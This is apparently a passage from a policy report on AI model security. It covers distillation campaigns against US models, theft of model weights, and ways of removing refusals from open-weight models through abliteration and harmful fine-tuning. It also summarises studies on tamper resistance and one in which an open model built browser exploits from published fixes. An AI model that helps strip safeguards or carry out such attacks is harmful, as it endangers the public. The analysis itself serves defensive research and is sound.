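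On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, and said the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

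China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The technique is common, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the advisory offered no evidence, but they write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so they are not impartial either.

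Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not put the laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm. The administration has also defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation, so it can punish only covert collection.

### How much distillation explains

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens by February. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since his own team's Olmo 3 model used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He warned that training on a teacher model's answers can unexpectedly make the student model worse, so using them well takes research.

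His main doubt concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. The best models now depend on it, and a model cannot replace its own attempts with another model's answers. Fedasiuk similarly credits DeepSeek's advance in January 2025 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

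The volumes have grown much larger since Lambert wrote in February. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Teacher models can also help with reinforcement learning by writing tasks and grading attempts, and Anthropic says several of the laboratories used Claude for this. Lambert's estimate of the effect may therefore be too low for late 2026, although he was still sceptical in July.

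The best evidence that access matters is a reported delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Citing one anonymous source, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the model missed its November target partly because defences against distillation had improved. New limits on renting American chips abroad may delay it further. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. These events fit Fedasiuk's prediction better than the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the work.

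### Why a student need not inherit its teacher's safeguards

A student model learns from the examples its developer chooses. A company that wants better programming sends the teacher programming tasks, gets few refusals in the answers, and can delete any that appear. The training then doesn't teach the student to refuse dangerous requests. The student also doesn't reproduce the teacher's filters unless its developer deliberately imitates what they block.

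A distilled model never had its teacher's protections, so the White House memorandum was misleading when it said that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The distilled model's developer has to add its own protections, through safety training and through filters on any hosted service. Some developers may do this well, but if they then publish the weights, users can remove these protections, as with any open model.

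Distillation may make a student model more dangerous even if none of the prompts are about dangerous subjects. Anthropic reports that in its research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Better reasoning helps a model use what it already learned in pre-training. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in tighter controls, but the finding is consistent with how fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge.

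The teacher's filters can still limit what a distiller collects. Z.ai first tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the filters degraded the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Strong filters on one model therefore protect that model's skills, but a distiller will look for a teacher with weaker filters.

### Theft of the weights

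Distillation usually copies only part of a model's ability, but a thief who takes the weights gets all of it. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
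| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

The study recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening the software they use to do so. It judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would require help from national security agencies.

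The best-known leak of model weights followed an authorized release. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them, and programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. The leak did little obvious harm, because LLaMA had no safety training to remove and was weak by today's standards. But it showed that a developer cannot control a file for long by vetting the people who receive it.

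Insiders also steal from companies that keep their weights private. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's chips and data centres, not model weights, but an employee may already have the access that an outside hacker needs, which is why RAND's third level exists.

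The companies' public statements fall well short of level 5. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard, which is close to RAND's level 3, is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, but a recommendation does not show what protection is in place. These statements are more than a year older than the strongest current models, which are much more valuable to thieves than Opus 4 was.

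In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports. RAND thought level 5 would need help from those agencies, among other things.

One of Anthropic's measures makes use of the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the network lets out one megabyte a second, then

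time to copy = size / rate = 2,000,000 MB / 1 MB per second ≈ 23 days

At 100 megabytes a second, the copy takes less than six hours. A rate limit therefore gives staff time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. It also doesn't hinder distillation, which collects text that the service is supposed to send out.

### What each leak leaves behind

| What escapes | What the provider can still do | What nobody can undo |
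|---|---|---|
| Access to the hosted model | Block the account, patch the model, read the logs | Use of answers already received |
| Ability, in a student its developer keeps private | Stop further collection and seek sanctions | The student's training, though its developer can withdraw it |
| Ability, in a student with published weights | Stop further collection | The student's release |
| The weights themselves | Pursue the thief and ask websites to remove copies | Use of any copy that survives |

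If Anthropic shuts out everyone who accessed Mythos Preview without permission, those people keep the answers they saved but don't have the model, so they can't add to the harm by asking it new questions.

Stolen weights and a published student model are as permanent as an open release, but the original's full capability may not spread as far. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it from others. That could limit the number of criminals who use it, but the government would still have a copy that the developer cannot monitor or patch. A published student is available to everyone, but it usually has only part of the teacher's ability. Asia Times reports that the White House memorandum said models distilled in this way do not replicate the original's full performance.

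A copied capability also becomes outdated as newer models appear. A distiller that loses access keeps what its model has learned but needs another way to access the next teacher model. Blocking an account therefore has some value even after the distiller has collected millions of exchanges.

### Defences against distillation and what they cost

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure covers Claude's written reasoning, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Even if Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90 percent, it would still collect about 15 million in three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

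Under one of these methods, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service checks whether a customer has changed earlier parts of a conversation before sending Claude's encrypted reasoning back. Distillers make such changes to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, but honest developers also make them, for example to shorten a long conversation or give the model a new tool. These developers now have to change their software or let the service drop the reasoning, which can significantly increase the amount of text they pay for. The rule at first covered only accounts created since August 31, 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, but it covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

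Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract its models' reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers flag less than 0.1% of legitimate requests and that, since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for a distiller, but a business sending a million requests a month could also pay for up to 1,000 that were wrongly blocked. Refunding those requests on appeal would be fairer and keep most of the deterrent.

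Anthropic bears other costs. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A competitor that doesn't block this traffic keeps the revenue, and distillers can move to it, as Z.ai did. Developers could warn one another about new account networks, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they share. Government guidance permitting narrow exchanges of security information would be an inexpensive improvement.

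The September advisory proposed a more troubling defence, in which providers would subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. This objection is stronger than the usual complaint about false alarms, because a customer whose request is refused can appeal or use another model, but one who receives subtly wrong code may put it into service.

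Limiting who can use a model seems to protect it better against distillation than against casual misuse. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview by September, even though outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. A few people can share a login unnoticed, but collecting millions of answers through a small group of known organisations would be much harder to hide. Lambert suggests that a company that considers distillation an extreme risk could offer its best models only inside its own products, though he doubts any leading laboratory will. Doing so would prevent honest developers from building on those models.

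## Safeguards that survive the release of weights

Once a model's weights are public, users can switch off its filters and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the file. The developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction works only where downstream developers adopt it.

Some protection can remain after a model's weights are released. The developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train it to resist tampering, or test how dangerous a tampered copy would be and decide not to publish. Websites that distribute open models and companies that run them for customers can also refuse some models. Keeping dangerous knowledge out has the best experimental results so far, but those results come from small models.

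### A test of models without refusals

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a pilot test of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The London nonprofit gave 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests drawn from real terrorist uses and graded almost 2,500 answers. Other people had deliberately removed the refusals from two of the open-weight models, a process known as abliteration, and these two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals, and around a third gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds.

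Among the unmodified models, Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom with the two models stripped of their safeguards. A developer can therefore train an open model to refuse about as well as a closed one, but anyone can download Falcon3 and undo that training.

The pilot was deliberately simple. Each test was one question in English with no follow-up or jailbreak, and the questions covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor. That is fair for the ordinary models, since a determined user would try again, and describing a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker would therefore not need to remove the safeguards from many of these models to get harmful answers.

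The scores of the two stripped models are weaker evidence than they appear. Two examples cannot show how hard it is to strip the newest and largest models. A model that complies with a request may not do the task well, and removing refusals can make it worse at other tasks. If the answers were spread evenly, each model gave only about 92 of them, so small differences in rank mean little. The result does confirm that a stripped model refuses almost nothing, so any remaining protection has to come from limits on its abilities.

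### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to limit what a model can do after its safeguards are removed is to stop it learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with and some without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

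Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

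The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing biology, they scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, probably because they could use general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those other methods but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

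The attack was still cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can afford this could easily train for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make. A professional virologist, however, might already have suitable papers. The filter therefore protects best against novices, who also have the most to gain from a model's help.

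### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular biology paper, but not without it. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user could supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool.

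Another defence, circuit breaking, is training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But none of the models resisted an attacker who fine-tuned them and then supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the papers themselves, so the model might add little. But a model might connect and explain papers that a novice could find but not follow. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no direct comparison of how large models with and without background knowledge perform on such work. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without that knowledge may well be at a disadvantage.

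A hosted service can turn this weakness into an advantage by training a model without the dangerous knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and letting only trusted customers' requests draw on it. If the provider misjudges an ordinary customer, or a jailbreak defeats the filters, the model itself can reveal less. Filtering training data therefore helps closed models as well as open ones, so it does not by itself close the gap between them.

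### How far filtering extends

Filtering works much better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory method, but it needs none to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Cybersecurity is difficult for another reason, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

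Results also depend on how carefully a developer filters. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt, on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or what they spent removing it, so it is hard to work out why some attempts fail.

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents could lose less useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that this gave a better balance between removing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones. The method became more effective as models grew, but they warned that the trend might reverse beyond 7 billion weights. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Today's leading open models are hundreds of times larger, so whether the trend reverses is the most important open question about filtering.

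Developers can also use the removed documents for training updates that make the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered text and applied such an update every 50 steps, using some of the medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained without a filter.

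At about 1 billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the model that also had this active suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from three times at 113 million weights. The suppression reduced general ability only slightly. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pre-training, or the length of perhaps 16 novels.

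Filtering failed after far less training in *DETER* than in *Deep Ignorance*. But *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer specific questions. A model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. Developers who claim that a model resists a given amount of training therefore need to say which ability they tested.

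### Biological models trained without viral data

Developers of some biological models have used the same approach with genetic sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model learned to predict DNA much as a language model learns to predict text. The institute left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Genetic data is easier to filter than ordinary text because genetic databases usually label each sequence with the organism it came from.

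In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore the ability. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model predicted viral sequences that were not in its training data better than both the original model and a version trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

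It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data did not include that virus. It scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning therefore restored some knowledge of viruses, but this test does not show that the fine-tuned model could be used to design a dangerous one.

Still, Evo 2's safeguard looks weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find or write suitable text, but many of the viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data are already in public databases, and limits on new data would not cover them.

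### Training a model to resist retraining

When a model already has dangerous knowledge, the developer can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. The aim is a model that stays useful as released and stays safe after someone else has trained it. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

U(θ) + λH(θ + δₖ)

Here U is the model's error on ordinary work, and δₖ is the change an attacker makes to the weights in k steps of training. H measures how harmful the model is after that change, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Some methods make the model keep refusing after the attack. Others allow the attack to remove the refusals but try to make the model useless at everything else, so the attacker gains nothing.

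The weak point of this approach is k, the number of fine-tuning steps in each simulated attack. The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before release, and an attacker can use a longer one afterwards. A model that withstands 300 steps may fail at 3,000. The defence also has to hold against the most skilled attacker, because the first person to succeed can upload the modified model for everyone else to download.

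Early results were poor. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo methods meant to make a model forget harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often say their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but that the best have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a more recent method that simulates longer attacks. The developer runs a harmful fine-tuning job of several hundred steps, records the total change in the weights, and then trains the model to behave safely both with and without that change. Reusing each recorded change for up to 1,000 training steps limits the computation to between 1.55 and 2.25 times that of ordinary safety training.

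The main test used a model with 1.5 billion weights and an attack of 2,000 steps. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one standard set that the model answered after the attack.

| Source of the attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset behind the simulated attacks (Beavertails) | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A second dataset (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 70.4% | 37.1% |
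| A third dataset (Toxic-DPO) | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The first row is one of the strongest results against an attacker who can change every weight. But most of the advantage disappeared with the third dataset, and a real attacker can use any data. The protection also weakened as the number of training examples grew. Even in the best case, the model answered almost one in five harmful requests, which is enough for an attacker who can ask again.

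In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how defences hold up when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They surveyed fifteen defences and applied six of them to four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times, and repeated this at three training speeds. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than they had been at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

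On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. In most runs the harm appeared during the first pass through the data, at about the same time as in the undefended model, which means many of the defences did not delay it much either.

The one clear exception was a defence known as VAA, which kept the score of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended Zephyr got only 42.5% on tests of general ability before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. Few people would choose it when they could download a better model. In some other runs the attack restored harmful behaviour but damaged the model's general ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

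The experiment also has limits. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once at each speed, used a single dataset, and left nine of the fifteen defences untested. They did not test PATCHER, which came out a month later. The defended Zephyr withstood three passes but might have failed with more. Still, an open-weight developer should not count on any current defence of this kind to hold for long against someone who has a copy of the model and time to attack it.

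### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that expects users to remove the safeguards can ask how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they acted as an attacker with OpenAI's own expertise and tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

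For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which a player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. Besides removing refusals, the training rewarded the model for getting better at these tasks.

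The tampered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged that, in both fields, o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. The researchers also compared the tampered model with other open models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

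This is a much better basis for a release than a test of the model's refusals. Few criminals could match OpenAI's skill at reinforcement learning, so if OpenAI could not make the model very dangerous, most attackers probably could not either. The study's result could also have stopped the release, because if the tampered model had reached the "High" level, OpenAI would have had little reason to rely on safeguards that users could remove.

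The test could only use the methods and tools of 2025, though. A later training method, better search software or a stronger model to learn from might make the same weights more capable. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger version of gpt-oss, and OpenAI could not patch or withdraw those copies. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, and tests on a computer imperfectly predict what someone could do in a laboratory.

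### Tests of later open models

OpenAI's example is not yet normal practice. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025.

| Measure for safety | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing a tampered version | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
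| Releasing in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways of tracing copies | 0 of 10 |

Some of the six mentions were only a sentence or two long. A developer may do more than it reports, but outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

No comparable study appears to be public for Moonshot's Kimi K3, Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo, three prominent releases of 2026. Ergo is the newest, so Amazon may still publish one. Mistral and Moonshot each have a particular reason to publish one, Mistral because its earlier models did poorly in the terrorism pilot and Moonshot because K3 is so capable.

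Before Kimi K3's weights were released, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the version Moonshot offered through its own service. On average, it completed 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. These results are useful evidence about the model as Moonshot served it, but they don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve by training K3 further, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss.

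Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 is among the ten families in the table, has since written a stricter standard with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Because open-weight developers cannot add controls after release, the framework, by Tse and colleagues, recommends that they act on lower levels of dangerous capability than closed developers do. This is the right principle, but its effect will depend on whether Z.ai ever delays or cancels a release because of it.

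A good test would need to cover more than fine-tuning, because merging a model with another one or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards. Casper and colleagues say no existing set of tests covers the full range of such changes. Small developers may lack the money or expertise to attack their own models well, in which case a government institute could do it for them.

### Releasing in stages

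A developer can also delay the final decision on publishing a model's weights by offering the model as a service first. During that time it can watch how people use the model, fix weaknesses, and let outsiders examine it. If something goes wrong, it can still withhold the weights.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows both the value and the limits of hosting a model before releasing its weights. The company opened its service on July 16, 2026, the two government institutes published their assessment on July 23, and the weights followed on July 27. The hosted stage gave the institutes time to test the model, but left only four days for anyone to act on their findings. A developer that has already announced a date for releasing the weights will also find it hard to delay or cancel the release.

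Hosted fine-tuning could make this stage more informative. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release may want to accept harmful training jobs, within a closely monitored service, to see what people will do with the weights later. An ordinary provider would want to refuse those jobs. Accepting them would need very careful handling, because the developer would be running dangerous models for the people most likely to misuse them.

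Giving the weights to a few approved researchers is more restrictive than releasing them publicly but riskier than hosted access, because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. Researchers have therefore looked for technical ways to share only part of a model.

In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Users cannot run the full model alone, and the developer can cut off their access. However, the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them. Nobody yet knows how hard this would be for a very large model.

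Two other ideas are further from practical use. A developer could tie a model to particular secure chips, which users would have to own. It could also release the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares each input. Current systems can run encrypted models only with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion. All three arrangements give the developer some of the control that hosting provides, but only until it publishes the full weights.

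### Repositories and companies that run open models

Most people get open models from a repository such as Hugging Face. A repository can remove a file, and Hugging Face also lets a model's publisher ask users for their details or approve each request before they download it. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models. It instead wants controls at the repositories, and wants governments to track the spread of versions whose safeguards have been removed.

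The number of models makes it difficult to find those whose safeguards have been removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that Hugging Face struggles to find and remove models that break its rules. Testing every upload would be expensive. Comparing the weights of two models can show whether one came from the other, but mapping a whole repository would take millions of comparisons. A developer can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, though ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make it undetectable.

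Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. Removal can still help, because a file that is hard to find will reach fewer casual users, and an abuser without technical skill may give up. Removal does little against an organised group, which needs to find only one copy.

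Companies that run open models for customers may be better placed to help, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size reported for Kimi K3, takes up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight. Just holding it in memory takes at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most users of such a model will need a company to run it for them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

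A company that serves an open model can use the same filters, logs and customer checks as the developer of a closed one, and can refuse to run versions whose refusals have been removed. Some of these companies, such as Together AI, also sell fine-tuning of open models and could screen those jobs too. These measures restore some of the protection that releasing the weights took away, at least against misuse by people who use the service.

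However, customers can switch to another host. Any company in any country can serve the same weights, and one that does fewer checks may be cheaper and more attractive to people with something to hide. Customers can also rent chips and run the model privately, in which case the cloud company may know who is paying but not which model is running. Rules for hosting companies could narrow these gaps for the largest models, but they would do much less for small ones, which people can run at home. In a few years, a model that fits on a laptop may be as capable as one that needs a data centre today.

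## What restriction achieves when similar weights are public

A developer can control its own model but not the models that other developers publish. Once someone releases an equally capable open model, a malicious user can download it and avoid the hosted service's filters. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models between three and seven months behind the best hosted ones. Hosting a leading model therefore provides protection for a limited time. The value of that protection depends on how much misuse it prevents and on what defenders do in the meantime.

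### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible. The analyst picks a specific threat, such as phishing emails, and works out how bad it already is without open models and how well current defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against. They found that the research at the time was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk.

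One argument against restriction is that keeping a model's weights private protects almost nobody if a model at least as good is already on Hugging Face, because criminals can use that one instead. Some developers have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

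Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, so on this measure the release did not add to what open models could already do.

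The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result when it tested longer attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, and that no open model had reached this level before. A model can be worse than other open models at writing single exploits but better at running a whole attack, so a claim of low marginal risk applies only to the abilities tested.

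The argument also cannot justify the first release at a new level of ability, only later ones, and every developer would like its release to count as a later one. Releases justified this way can still lead to the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about.

### What a delay is worth

For a model that is ahead of every open one, a simple formula gives a rough value for hosting:

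harm avoided = b × H × T

Here b is the share of misuse that hosting blocks, H is the expected harm per month if the weights were public, and T is the number of months until an equally capable open model appears. H should exclude harm people could already do with weaker open models, since those remain available.

Suppose, for illustration, that hosting blocks 80% of misuse and that H is 10 units of harm a month. If the delay T is three months, hosting avoids 0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24 units of harm. If it is seven months, hosting avoids 56. If an equivalent open model already exists, T is zero and hosting avoids nothing.

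The formula treats each month's harm as separate, so a month without misuse is a clear gain. That is reasonable for fraud but works less well for attacks on software, because a criminal who cannot break into a hospital's network in March may do it in June. The delay prevents the harm only if somebody repairs the flaw in the meantime.

Suppose also that defenders repair 5% of the vulnerable systems each month of the delay, and that the open model causes harm for a year after it appears. After a three-month delay, the monthly harm is 8.5 units instead of 10, which prevents 18 units of harm over the year. After a seven-month delay, it is 6.5 units, which prevents 42. Repairs also slightly reduce the harm from misuse that gets past the provider during the delay.

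| Units of harm avoided by hosting (invented inputs) | 3-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders make no repairs | 24 | 56 |
| Defenders make repairs only because they have the delay | 42 | 100 |
| Defenders would have made the same repairs just as fast after an open release | 22 | 46 |

The last row matters because an open release also gives defenders the model, on the same day as attackers. If defenders would have made their repairs just as quickly after an open release, the repairs are not a benefit of hosting. Hosting then avoids slightly less harm than in the first row, because there is less left to attack. If hosting gets defenders to act sooner than they otherwise would, its value in this example roughly doubles.

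Anthropic's experience gives some support to the hopeful case for restriction. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) credits Project Glasswing with giving trusted defenders a head start in finding flaws in critical software. An open release would have reached many more defenders, but probably without the direct support and free credits that Glasswing's partners received.

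Finding a flaw only starts the repair, though, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much an open model could do with that information. They gave GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users.

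The model built web pages that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited them, with no further click. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and the fastest took 12 hours, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including the test environment. The model needed a second flaw that nobody had published to attack the most recent versions. The researchers reported that flaw and Mozilla fixed it. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after similar spending.

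In the formula, a repair should count only when it reaches users. If defenders use the delay to find flaws but publish the fixes slowly, they may give anyone with the next open model a list of targets. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

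### How far behind the open models are

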